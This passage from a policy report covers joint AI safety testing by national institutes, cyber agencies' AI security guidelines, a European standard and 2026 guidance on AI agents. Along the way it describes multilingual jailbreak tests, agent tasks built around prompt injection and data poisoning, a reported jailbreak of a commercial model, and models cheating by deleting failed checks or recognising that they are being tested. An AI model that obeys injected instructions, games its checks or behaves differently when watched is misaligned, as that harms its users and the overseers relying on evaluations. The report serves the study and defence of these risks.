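In the second exercise, the institutes tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages. They translated English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 translated prompts in total (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). The full set of 699 prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, but the institutes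 translated only part of it for some languages.

Singapore's institute put the prompts to both models. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Staff at the institutes then reviewed the answers in the languages they knew, and their verdict overrode the third model's where the two differed.

On average, people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The institutes did not disclose which model was which. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10–15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

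The judge model disagreed with human reviewers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, and Telugu, at 15.0%. The usual cause was an answer that opened with a warning and then helped. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but explained what condition the hair would have to be in. The human reviewer rejected the answer for giving this help, while the judge accepted it because of the warning.

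Translation also caused problems. The Canadian team, which was responsible for Cantonese, assessed the answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt meant to test respect for copyright involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but Eliot's copyright in Canada had expired in 2016, so the model had no reason to refuse. Vij and colleagues conclude that testers should adapt prompts to each culture rather than just translate them.

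The institutes list limitations that make the results indicative at best. The figures for each language come from a single run, few people reviewed each language, and two models cannot represent the whole field. The institutes also merged the jailbreak prompts with the instructions that developers normally give a model separately, so it was less clear which instructions the model should obey. A gap of a few percentage points between two languages therefore means little. The finding about superficial warnings is more robust, because reviewers saw the same behaviour in several languages and categories of harm.

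### Agents and unreliable judges

For the third exercise the institutes turned to AI agents. In the part led by Singapore, the tasks concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, list datasets that add up to 158 tasks, half of them on each risk. The tasks took three forms:

- The user asks for something harmful, such as another person's chat history. The agent should refuse.
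- The user asks for something harmless, but a file that the agent opens contains a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent should ignore the instruction.
- The user asks for something harmless that contains a trap. One task was to post some tweets from a file, one of which included a password. The agent should leave it out or ask first.

An agent failed if it carried out any part of a harmful action or refused a harmless task outright, so it could not pass by refusing everything. The software tools were simulations written for the exercise, which prevented real damage but made the tests less realistic, as Seah and colleagues acknowledge. They also caution that people can interpret the intent of some tasks differently, and that the purpose was to find problems of method, not to rate the models.

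The main problem was scoring. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026), a study led by researchers at Oxford and the Centre for AI Security and Access, reports that judge models and people disagreed in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge. The upper figure is very poor, since a coin toss would disagree with a human reviewer half the time. In most risk categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The choice of judges may have contributed, since one judge's developer claims support only for English. An agent's record is also harder to grade than a chat answer, because the judge has to follow a series of actions and compare them with the agent's account of them.

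Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise published by October 2026. The institutes have therefore not published a joint test of any model from the past year, although they have continued their individual work.

### What the members agreed on, and what they left open

After the third exercise, the Network put more of its effort into written guidance. CAISI hosted the other members and outside researchers in San Diego in December 2025, and the Network published their conclusions in February 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement.

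Evaluators should decide beforehand what they are testing for and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They should choose deliberately between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in ordinary use, the choice that made the American and British reading scores differ. They should check test records for faults, state how uncertain the results are, and account for differences in language and culture. They should report each evaluation separately, with main findings that a non-specialist can understand. Several of these points reflect problems that arose in the exercises.

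All of this would be familiar to a laboratory scientist. It is useful because ten governmental bodies have accepted it, so an institute that doubts another's result can cite it when asking how the other reached that result.

The members left five questions open. The most important is whether evaluations should start from a risk model, meaning an account of how the ability being tested could lead to real-world harm. Such a model ties a test to a concrete danger, but participants noted that many evaluations, such as those using public benchmarks, do not measure risk. The question matters because governments set up these institutes to study danger.

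The members also did not settle what evaluators should do first when money and time are short, how much they should publish, how flexible a standard report template should be, or how to test a whole AI system as well as the model inside it. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises answers that three members have since offered. Canada's institute favours as much openness as possible, but would withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard. France's institute recommends starting from the decision that the test will inform, and running light tests before expensive ones. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems in realistic conditions. None of the three focused on risk models.

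### The 2026 guide to automated evaluation

The Network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. It is voluntary advice for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not build. In *Best Practice: Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science takes an evaluator through the work in order:

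1. **Define the objective.** Evaluators state why they are testing and exactly which ability they want to measure. They then check that the test measures that ability and not something merely related to it.
2. **Choose the test.** They survey existing benchmarks and read sample questions. They avoid tests that are too easy to separate the best models, and consider whether a model may have seen the questions in training.
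3. **Design the procedure.** They score every model by the same criteria. The prompts may differ between models if the aim is to find out what each can do at its best, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back.
4. **Draw out the ability.** They try different prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results from another. As a rule of thumb, they use 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keep 20–30% unseen until the end. Otherwise they may end up with a prompt that works only on the questions they tuned it on.
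5. **Check the scoring.** If a judge model does the grading, they compare a representative sample of its verdicts with human ones. They run each question several times where they can afford it.
6. **Write the code and run the test.** They label each version of the code, begin with small trial runs, and keep full records of what the model received and produced, along with all the settings.
7. **Look for faults.** They read transcripts, especially of failures and odd results, and report the uncertainty in the final figures.

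The last step covers the two behaviours that Bengio and colleagues had found to be increasing, exploiting loopholes and recognising tests. A model might exploit a loophole by searching for the answers online or deleting a check it has failed. Evaluators can reduce such cheating by cutting off internet access. They have no comparable remedy for a model that recognises a test, and the Network warns that a model may do so without mentioning it. The guide recommends that evaluators report any awareness they observe and discuss how it affects the results.

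The Network also suggests that evaluators compare early results with scores published by the developer or others, and investigate large differences, because a faulty set-up can make a model look weaker than it is. This comparison would have caught Singapore's problem with GSM8K. But evaluators who look for faults only when their scores are lower than the developer's will tend to agree with the developer.

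The guide's main weakness is its narrow scope. It covers only automated ability tests that use existing benchmarks. It leaves out tests of safeguards and of agents, although the Network had already run joint exercises on both. It also leaves out studies of whether a model gives people meaningful help with a difficult task, and tests of how a model tends to behave. These last two methods bear most directly on the two dangers ministers named in Seoul, which were help with chemical or biological weapons and evasion of human oversight.

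One reason to begin with simpler, automated tests is that new evaluators will probably run them first; another is that members could agree on them more easily. The Network based much of the document on draft guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, so the United States has remained an active contributor under the new name. For now, the guide will mainly help with the tests that matter least to catastrophic risk. The members say they will turn next to further best practices, with particular attention to agents.

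### Who ran the tests

Members can agree on methods that not all of them can use. Adan and colleagues used the published reports to record what each institute did in each of the three exercises. The United States did not take part in the third, so the ten members have 29 records in total.

| Member | Exercises with a documented role | Exercises it led or helped to lead | Exercises in which it ran models |
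|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| European Union | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In every exercise, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. There are no documented model runs by Kenya or Canada, but Kenya's contribution grew. In the second exercise, its staff reviewed answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the third, they also created ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. Canada did similar work on Cantonese and Farsi. Since Canada is a rich country, a lack of national wealth cannot fully explain the division of labour.

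An institute that runs the models can repeat a test, change a setting and investigate a strange result, as the three leaders did with the mathematics scores, but one that only reviews answers depends on others to do this. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of an exercise, and be free to publish separately.

They acknowledge their study's limits. It relies on published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than that of other members, so some members may have had roles that nobody documented. The report on the first exercise names only the three leaders, so seven of the 29 records are blank. The documents also do not show whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models. Either may have preferred to specialise in languages.

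Adan and colleagues observe that automated scoring of agents worked worst in the languages of participants with the least control over the tools, though they stress that they cannot show a causal link. The second exercise does not fit this pattern. The judge and human reviewers disagreed most in Japanese, although Japan helped lead that exercise and ran its own tests, and Kiswahili was not among the six languages with disagreement above 5%.

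The dependence is also less severe when the datasets and models are public. Singapore's institute published the datasets from the second exercise with its open-source testing software, and anyone can download the two models. Kenya could therefore repeat much of that exercise if it had the computing power, but it could not do the same with a new frontier model that a company keeps on its own servers.

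### Washington's order of June 2026

Even the institutes that led the exercises still need the developer's consent to test the newest models, and the developer has to obey its own government.

Anthropic began releasing Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards that block or redirect sensitive requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, on 9 June 2026. According to the Estonian news report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (am.ee, 2026), Anthropic reserved Mythos 5 itself for vetted government cyber defenders and research partners.

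Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreigners' access to both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the order as an export control directive based on national security powers. The order covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans.

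In its letter, the government did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that would let people use Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. LBC reported in *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* that the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and disagreed that this justified withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people. LBC called the order a major escalation because American export controls had until then focused on chips and the tools for making AI work, not on access to the models.

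The restrictions were temporary. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, an Azerbaijani report that relays the *Financial Times*, says Anthropic took the models off the world market for several weeks. It also reports that the European Commission called security a shared problem and warned against measures that discriminate against partners. According to am.ee, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the shutdown had affected customers in both countries and raised the question of technological sovereignty.

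It is not publicly known whether the order stopped allied institutes from testing the two models. The order as Anthropic described it would have covered British and Japanese government testers, because they are foreign nationals. But the US government may have privately allowed exceptions, and the institutes may have completed their main tests before the order. Britain's institute later published findings on unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5, so it had worked with that model at some stage. The firm evidence from June concerns customers, and it shows that the US government had a legal means of cutting off allies within hours and was willing to use it.

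### Models withheld from Britain's institute

The evidence is clearer for September. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving Britain's institute access beforehand. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access at release. If so, the company had excluded every member of the Network except the American one.

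Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relays the story and cites a senior official, who said Washington wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official called this the policy for "every new frontier model". ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro published its article.

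Only weeks earlier, Britain's institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either the policy had exceptions, or American officials had finished examining Astra in time for the British to examine it too.

Washington's reason is understandable, since a model that can find unknown software flaws is useful to attackers, and a government may want to repair its own systems before anyone else gets the model. But its allies have systems to repair as well. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported Narayan as saying that two British government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. A delay also defeats much of the purpose of testing before release if the company launches the model in the meantime, because the institute can no longer report problems in time for the company to fix them before launch.

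On 5 October, Narayan announced that Britain had kept its pre-release access to the most powerful models. NDTV Profit described this as a reversal of American policy, but there is little public evidence of a full reversal. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the announcement did not specify all the models being tested. Narayan named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while the reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic.

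Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The press reports describe an understanding that covers only Britain. Neither the Network's points of consensus nor its guide gives any member a right to test a model, so the other institutes have to make their own arrangements with the companies and with Washington.

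## The 2023 guidelines for secure AI system development

National cyber agencies have issued joint advice on AI security since the month of the Bletchley summit. They need no permission to do so, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute needs a company's consent, and sometimes the US government's, to test a new model. On 27 November 2023 the British National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released guidelines on building AI systems that attackers cannot easily corrupt, hijack or steal from. Agencies from 16 other countries added their names. The guidelines are advisory, but parts of them have since been included in a European standard.

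### Who endorsed them

The NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* list 23 agencies from 18 countries: Australia, Canada, Chile, Czechia, Estonia, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, Nigeria, Norway, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States has three agencies on the list, and Estonia, Japan and Poland have two each.

Some official accounts differ from this list. The British press release, the NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, has the right totals, but its country-by-country list omits Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs and so names only 22 agencies. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) later wrote of 19 international partners, possibly meaning the 19 listed agencies from outside Britain and the United States.

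No Chinese agency endorsed the guidelines, although China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration a few weeks earlier. This is not surprising, because several of the endorsing bodies, including the US National Security Agency (NSA) and South Korea's National Intelligence Service, are intelligence agencies. They spend much of their time defending against certain states and would not invite those states to help draft security advice.

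### How agencies make joint guidance

One agency usually drafts joint guidance, sometimes with a close partner, and circulates it to agencies abroad, which comment and decide whether to add their names. Officials call this last step "co-sealing" because each agency's seal or logo appears on the document. The NCSC led the work on the 2023 guidelines, and CISA helped to develop the text. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023) describes the guidelines as a British-led product that other agencies endorsed.

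Seventeen outside organisations contributed to the guidelines, eleven of them companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir. The rest were research bodies such as RAND and the Alan Turing Institute. The companies know how AI systems work in practice, so it made sense to consult them, but they were also helping to write advice about their own responsibilities. The public cannot see who proposed or removed which passage. The finished text assigns most of the work to providers of AI, so any attempt by a company to shift the burden to its customers largely failed.

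An agency that adds its name to the guidelines endorses the advice but does not commit its government to pass a law, spend money or follow the advice in its own systems. The agencies disclaim liability for damage from using the document, except where the law imposes it. No developer was a party to any agreement, and nobody can enforce the text against one. At the launch, however, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, Alejandro Mayorkas, called the guidelines a "historic agreement" that developers must invest in protecting customers, and the NCSC's press release describes the agencies as "signatories".

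The two lead agencies made one promise about their own conduct, to review the guidelines regularly, as Claire W wrote in *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, a blog post from the NCSC's policy team. Two years later, European standards-writers still cited the 2023 edition.

### The threats

AI systems have all the weaknesses of ordinary software and some of their own. The agencies call attacks on the parts of a system that learn from data "adversarial machine learning". Such attacks can make a model perform worse, let someone take unauthorized actions, or extract confidential information. The guidelines deal with four main threats.

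- **Poisoned training data.** An attacker plants false or malicious examples in the data from which a model learns, or in the user feedback that later adjusts it. The model then behaves wrongly, perhaps only when it meets a particular trigger, and its developer may not notice until long after training.
- **Instructions hidden in inputs.** This attack, which the safety institutes tried on AI agents in their third joint exercise, is called prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its orders and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and may mistake the second for the first.
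- **Theft of the model.** A thief can copy the weights directly. A patient attacker may instead send a model many questions and use the answers to build an imitation, or to reconstruct some of the private data used in training.
- **Weak points in suppliers' software.** Most AI systems include models, data and code from several sources, and a flaw in any of them can expose the whole. Even a downloaded model file can run an attacker's code when someone opens it, so the agencies advise developers to treat such files as untrusted software and to scan and isolate them.

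### Why the burden falls on providers

The agencies first distinguish between a provider, who prepares the data and designs, deploys and maintains the system, and a user, who enters a question and gets an answer. They acknowledge that this division is increasingly out of date, because providers build their products from other companies' models and services. End users of these products can hardly tell who is responsible for what.

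Under the guidelines, whoever supplies an AI component should take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the supply chain. The provider can inspect a model's training data, whereas customers usually have no access to it and would not know what to look for. One repair by the provider also protects every customer at once. Providers should build in protections where they can and make the safest setting the default. If they cannot remove a risk, they should tell customers what risk they are accepting and how to use the component securely.

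Giving providers responsibility for security follows the "secure by design" approach that CISA and its partners were already urging on the software industry. This is reasonable, but it costs providers money, as the agencies acknowledge, and the guidelines include no incentive to spend it. Customers who want these protections have to obtain them by contract.

The line between provider and customer is also not always clear. In an endnote, the definition of a provider includes any public authority that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A public body that considers itself a buyer may therefore have a provider's responsibilities.

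### The four parts, applied to a hospital

Suppose a public hospital wants an assistant that drafts discharge letters from patients' notes. It hires a software company, which builds the assistant on a language model from another company, the model developer. The assistant sends text to the model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another's services. The hospital puts its own name on the assistant and offers it to doctors. Under the note just described, the hospital and both companies are providers. If the hospital had bought a finished product under the software company's brand, it would have been closer to a user.

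**Secure design** comes before anyone writes code. The agencies want managers and developers to understand the threats and to assess how a compromise of part of the system would affect users, the organisation and society. They recommend checking the security of any outside supplier, giving the system only the access it needs, and restricting the actions it can take. They also note that a simpler model may be easier to explain and audit than a large one.

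The hospital would first consider whether it needs a language model at all, since a template filled in automatically from the record might be enough. If it goes ahead, it would let the assistant read only the notes of the patient being discharged. The assistant could write a draft, but not send it or change a prescription. A hidden instruction in a referral letter might then spoil one draft, which a doctor could catch, but it could not make the assistant email a thousand records to a stranger. These limits are probably the most valuable protection in the example, because they work even if the model follows the malicious instruction.

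**Secure development** is mostly about knowing what the system contains. Providers should hold their suppliers to the standards they apply to other software, keep track of models, data, prompts and logs, and be able to restore a known good version. They should document the sources of training data and the system's limits. They should also manage "technical debt", the extra work later caused by shortcuts taken to finish a product sooner. This debt tends to be high in AI because products change so fast.

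The software company is responsible for most of this work, but the hospital has to ask for it. The hospital would want a record of which model the assistant uses, what standing instructions the company gave it, and which outside code it includes. It would protect the assistant's logs as carefully as medical records, because the logs will contain much of the same information. The agencies also advise having an alternative ready for critical systems, which here means doctors writing the letters themselves, as they did before.

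**Secure deployment** covers protecting the infrastructure and the model, planning for incidents, and releasing the system. Providers should control access to the model and watch for suspicious patterns of queries. They should publish cryptographic hashes of the model files, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a file, so that customers can check that their copy is genuine. They should release a system only after a security evaluation that includes red teaming, in which testers attack it as an adversary would.

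The three organisations would divide these tasks. The model developer would guard the weights, which the hospital never sees. The software company would test the assistant with letters that contain hidden instructions. The hospital would decide who may disconnect the assistant outside working hours and train its staff to recognise an attack. The agencies say that customers should get good audit logs at no extra charge, which would help a hospital find out whose records had leaked.

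**Secure operation and maintenance** continues for as long as the system runs. Providers should monitor the system's inputs and outputs within the limits of privacy law. They should install updates automatically by default but test major ones as if they were new products, because changing the model can change the system's behaviour in unintended ways. They should also let customers try new versions early, let researchers look for flaws, and share what they learn from incidents.

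For the hospital, an update may be more likely than an attack to cause trouble. The model developer might replace its model with a better one, and the letters might then begin to leave out allergies. If the hospital has early access to the new model, it can run it on old cases and compare the letters before switching. This requires the model developer to offer early access and the software company to pass it on. The agencies recommend both, but a single hospital may have little bargaining power with a large AI company.

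### The joint documents that followed

Cyber agencies issued four more joint documents over the next two years: *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* in January 2024, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in April 2024, *AI Data Security* in May 2025, and *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025.

| Document | Lead | Countries whose agencies put their names to it |
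|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for secure AI system development, November 2023 | British NCSC, with CISA | 18 |
| Engaging with Artificial Intelligence, January 2024 | Australian Signals Directorate | 11: the Five Eyes (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), Germany, Israel, Japan, Norway, Singapore and Sweden |
| Deploying AI Systems Securely, April 2024 | NSA | 5: the Five Eyes |
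| AI Data Security, May 2025 | NSA | 4: the Five Eyes without Canada |
| AI in Operational Technology, December 2025 | CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate | 7: the Five Eyes, Germany and the Netherlands |

The Australian document of January 2024 is for organisations that use AI rather than build it, a group the 2023 guidelines mostly did not address. It describes the main threats and then gives managers questions to consider, such as whether they understand the system's limits, how it will affect their privacy obligations, and what they will do if it fails. It also covers confident but false model output, which can occur without an attack.

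In April 2024 the agencies published guidance for organisations that run somebody else's model on their own computers or in a private cloud. These organisations hold the model's weights and have to guard them, so the advice is more technical. The agencies advise them to check that the model file is genuine before using it, keep the weights in specially protected hardware, and assume that an intruder may already be inside the network. The hospital in the example would get little from this document unless it switched from the API to a model it ran itself.

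*AI Data Security* expands on the warning about poisoned data. It describes an attack on the many public datasets that list web addresses instead of storing copies of the pages. When the owner of a listed website lets the domain lapse, an attacker can buy it and change the content, and the next developer to download the dataset collects the altered version. The agencies recommend recording where data came from, using digital signatures to detect changes, and watching for drift, which is a gradual divergence between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

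The December 2025 document covers operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes in places such as power stations and waterworks, where a mistake can injure people or cut off a city's water. The agencies tell operators to establish first that AI is a better choice than existing methods, to keep a person responsible for decisions, and to make sure the plant can fail safely if the AI fails. They warn against using language models to make safety decisions. The document is considerably more sceptical in tone than the 2023 text, but its subject is much narrower. In 2026 the Five Eyes agencies issued separate guidance on AI agents.

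The later documents all have fewer endorsers than the first, but this is weak evidence of fading interest, because the lead agency chooses whom to approach and a specialised document may interest fewer agencies. American agencies led or helped to lead two of these documents in 2025, after the US government had refused to sign the Paris summit statement, so technical cooperation on AI security continued despite the political dispute.

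### From guidance to a European standard

A standard is more useful than guidance for writing a contract or checking a product, because it separates what an organisation must do to conform from what is only recommended. Britain set out to turn the guidelines into a standard in two steps.

Between May and August 2024, DSIT consulted on a code of practice. DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), published on 31 January 2025, reports that 80% of respondents supported the plan and that support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. People who answer such consultations mostly care about the subject already, so these figures do not show how industry as a whole felt. The code is voluntary and has thirteen principles. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, as standards bodies do.

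DSIT wrote the code for submission to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), one of three organisations that the European Union officially recognises as standards bodies. ETSI has more than 900 members, including companies and government bodies, from over 60 countries. It published a first version as a technical specification in April 2025. National standards organisations then voted on a stronger version, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which became European standard EN 304 223 on 8 December. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

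The 2023 guidelines are one of 25 references in the ETSI standard, which cites them under seven of its thirteen principles. The standard borrows more from the guidelines than these citations show. Several principles have nearly the same titles as sections of the guidelines, and some sentences are almost identical, such as the advice to tell users whether employees or partners may review their data. The main change is in how firm the wording is.

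| Subject | Guidelines of 2023 | European standard of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use AI | Be confident that AI suits the task | Requires a documented assessment of the need and the security risks |
| Outside suppliers | Evaluate the supplier's own security | Requires this, and recommends making sure that the supplier follows the standard |
| Flaws that researchers find | Let researchers look for flaws and report them | Requires a published policy on how to report them |
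| Training data from public sources | Document the sources | Requires a record of how and where the developer got the data, and recommends noting the address and date |
| Retiring a system | Include it in life-cycle plans | Requires secure deletion of the relevant data and settings |

ETSI also adopted the British code's clearer division of roles. In the hospital example, the two companies would be "developers", the hospital a "system operator" and probably a "data custodian", and the doctors "end-users". Each principle on design, development and maintenance lists the roles it mainly concerns, which removes much of the uncertainty about who counts as a provider. The British code oddly defines "affected entities" as people and technologies "not directly affected by AI systems". Read literally, this would exclude the patients whose letters the assistant writes. ETSI reproduced the wording,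 which looks like a mistake.

The standard remains voluntary and binds only organisations that claim conformity or promise it in a contract. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the entry for the standard from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists no related EU directive or regulation, so conforming may not satisfy the EU's AI Act. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article by the British technology trade body techUK, reported in January 2026 that ETSI was still developing the procedure for assessing conformity, so conformity was at first hard to prove by any common method.

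A government can then write a standard into law. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*, an Australian trade report, describes how Australia did this with an earlier ETSI standard for internet-connected consumer devices. Australia passed a Cyber Security Act in 2024, and since 4 March 2026 its rules have required manufacturers and suppliers to meet security requirements based on that standard. Governments could do the same with the AI standard, but endorsing the original guidelines does not oblige them to.

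### Thin evidence of uptake

Agencies such as the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) republished the guidelines, as did the American Hospital Association, and ETSI and DSIT built on them. But there is very little evidence that anyone built a safer system because of them. Their publicly documented use is mainly by cyber agencies and standards-writers, not in procurement rules or regulators' decisions, and there seems to be no survey of whether AI providers follow them.

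The best figures come from Britain and concern ordinary organisations. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which covered businesses and charities between August and December 2025, found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24% had security practices to manage the risks, or about 7% of all British businesses two years after the guidelines came out.

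Some of the other 76% were still only considering AI and had nothing yet to secure, so the figure somewhat overstates how careless British businesses are. It also doesn't show a decline from early 2024. IFF Research (2025) found that 47% of businesses had no specific arrangements for AI's risks at that time, but its survey covered only businesses already using AI.

Only 1% of businesses in the later survey named the NCSC as a source of security advice. The guidelines could still help a business whose supplier had read them, and the agencies were relying on this. But customers put little pressure on suppliers. Only 15% of businesses, and 48% of large ones, review the risks that their immediate suppliers pose. A public hospital is more like a large business than a small one, so the hospital in the example has a fair chance of asking the right questions, but most of the software company's other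 customers probably will not ask them.

A low figure would not prove that the guidelines had failed. Much of the advice is general good practice, and a company may follow it without having heard of the document, so the guidelines' effect is almost impossible to isolate. SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) criticized this generality at the launch, calling the guidelines "a curious collection of common sense suggestions" that repeated long-standing security advice. That is partly true of the sections on logging, updates and access, but less true of the advice on poisoned data and hidden instructions, threats that most software developers had never had to think about.

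### Whether a system should exist at all

A more serious objection is that the guidelines cover how to secure an AI system but not whether anyone should build it. A government could follow every recommendation to protect a system it had built to track dissidents.

Taken literally, the objection is wrong, because the agencies' advice on secure design tells providers to be confident that AI is the most appropriate way to do the task and to weigh ethical and legal requirements, among other things. The European standard goes further and requires a written assessment. But both documents leave the judgement to the organisation that wants the system, and neither describes a case in which AI should not be used. The agencies also expressly exclude tests of safety and fairness from the guidelines' scope, so the hospital's assistant could resist every attack and still write dangerous letters because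 the model is bad at medicine.

The argument for this narrow scope is that it made agreement possible. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the text 25 days after the Bletchley summit closed. They would have needed far longer to agree on which uses of AI are acceptable, and Chile, Israel, Nigeria and Norway might never have agreed. By contrast, nearly everyone who runs an AI system has an interest in protecting it from theft and sabotage.

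The 25 days between the summit and the guidelines exaggerate the speed of the work, since the NCSC must have begun before the summit. Its head, Lindy Cameron, had called in June for developers to build security into AI from the start. Still, the comparison with Seoul supports the defence of the guidelines. The cyber agencies finished their work on a question on which they already largely agreed, while ministers in Seoul took on the harder question of how much danger is too much and never produced the thresholds they had planned.

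The guidelines' narrow scope would be harder to defend if governments treated them as their answer to AI risk in general. The agencies did not present them that way, and rightly call security a necessary precondition for safety. Legislators and regulators should decide whether a particular model is too dangerous to build, and a cyber agency has no authority to do so.

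## The 2026 Five Eyes guidance on AI agents

The 2023 guidelines left each organisation to judge whether AI suited a task. On 1 May 2026, six cyber agencies gave stricter advice about AI agents in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The voluntary guidance recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

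### Who wrote it and for whom

The guidance comes from the Australian Signals Directorate, the American agencies CISA and NSA, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Canadian Centre's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* says that Canada joined the Australian agency and its other partners, which suggests that Australia led the work.

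The agencies wrote the guidance for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure. Its 28 pages contain more than 100 recommended practices, grouped by whether they mainly concern the developers, vendors or operators of agents. The agencies do not rank the practices, so a small organisation has to work out which to adopt first.

The agencies define an agent as a language model combined with software tools, outside data, memory and a way of planning. An agent can pursue a loosely worded goal without a person approving each step, and some agents create other agents to do parts of the job. An agent that misunderstands a request may delete a file or send money, rather than just give a bad answer as a chatbot would.

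The agencies want organisations to consider alternatives before adopting an agent, including dropping a low-value process. They also advise managing agents under existing security rules, since an agent is still software that runs on computers and networks. Until methods for securing and testing agents mature, the agencies want operators to assume that an agent may behave unexpectedly and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

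The agencies are less consistent about how strictly to limit an agent's tasks. In the introduction they advise using agents "only" for low-risk tasks, but in the conclusion they recommend "beginning with" such tasks, and many of their safeguards are for high-stakes actions. They also observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and the NSA encouraged defence organisations that use agents to adopt the recommended measures. The most workable reading is that operators should start with low-risk tasks and extend an agent's authority only when there is evidence that it behaves well.

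### Five categories of risk

Privilege risks arise when an agent can do more than its job requires. The agencies describe a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in its workflow gains all that access, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone with little authority gets a more powerful program to act for them. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and the least access its task needs. Its credentials should expire when the job ends, and the system should check its authority at every request.

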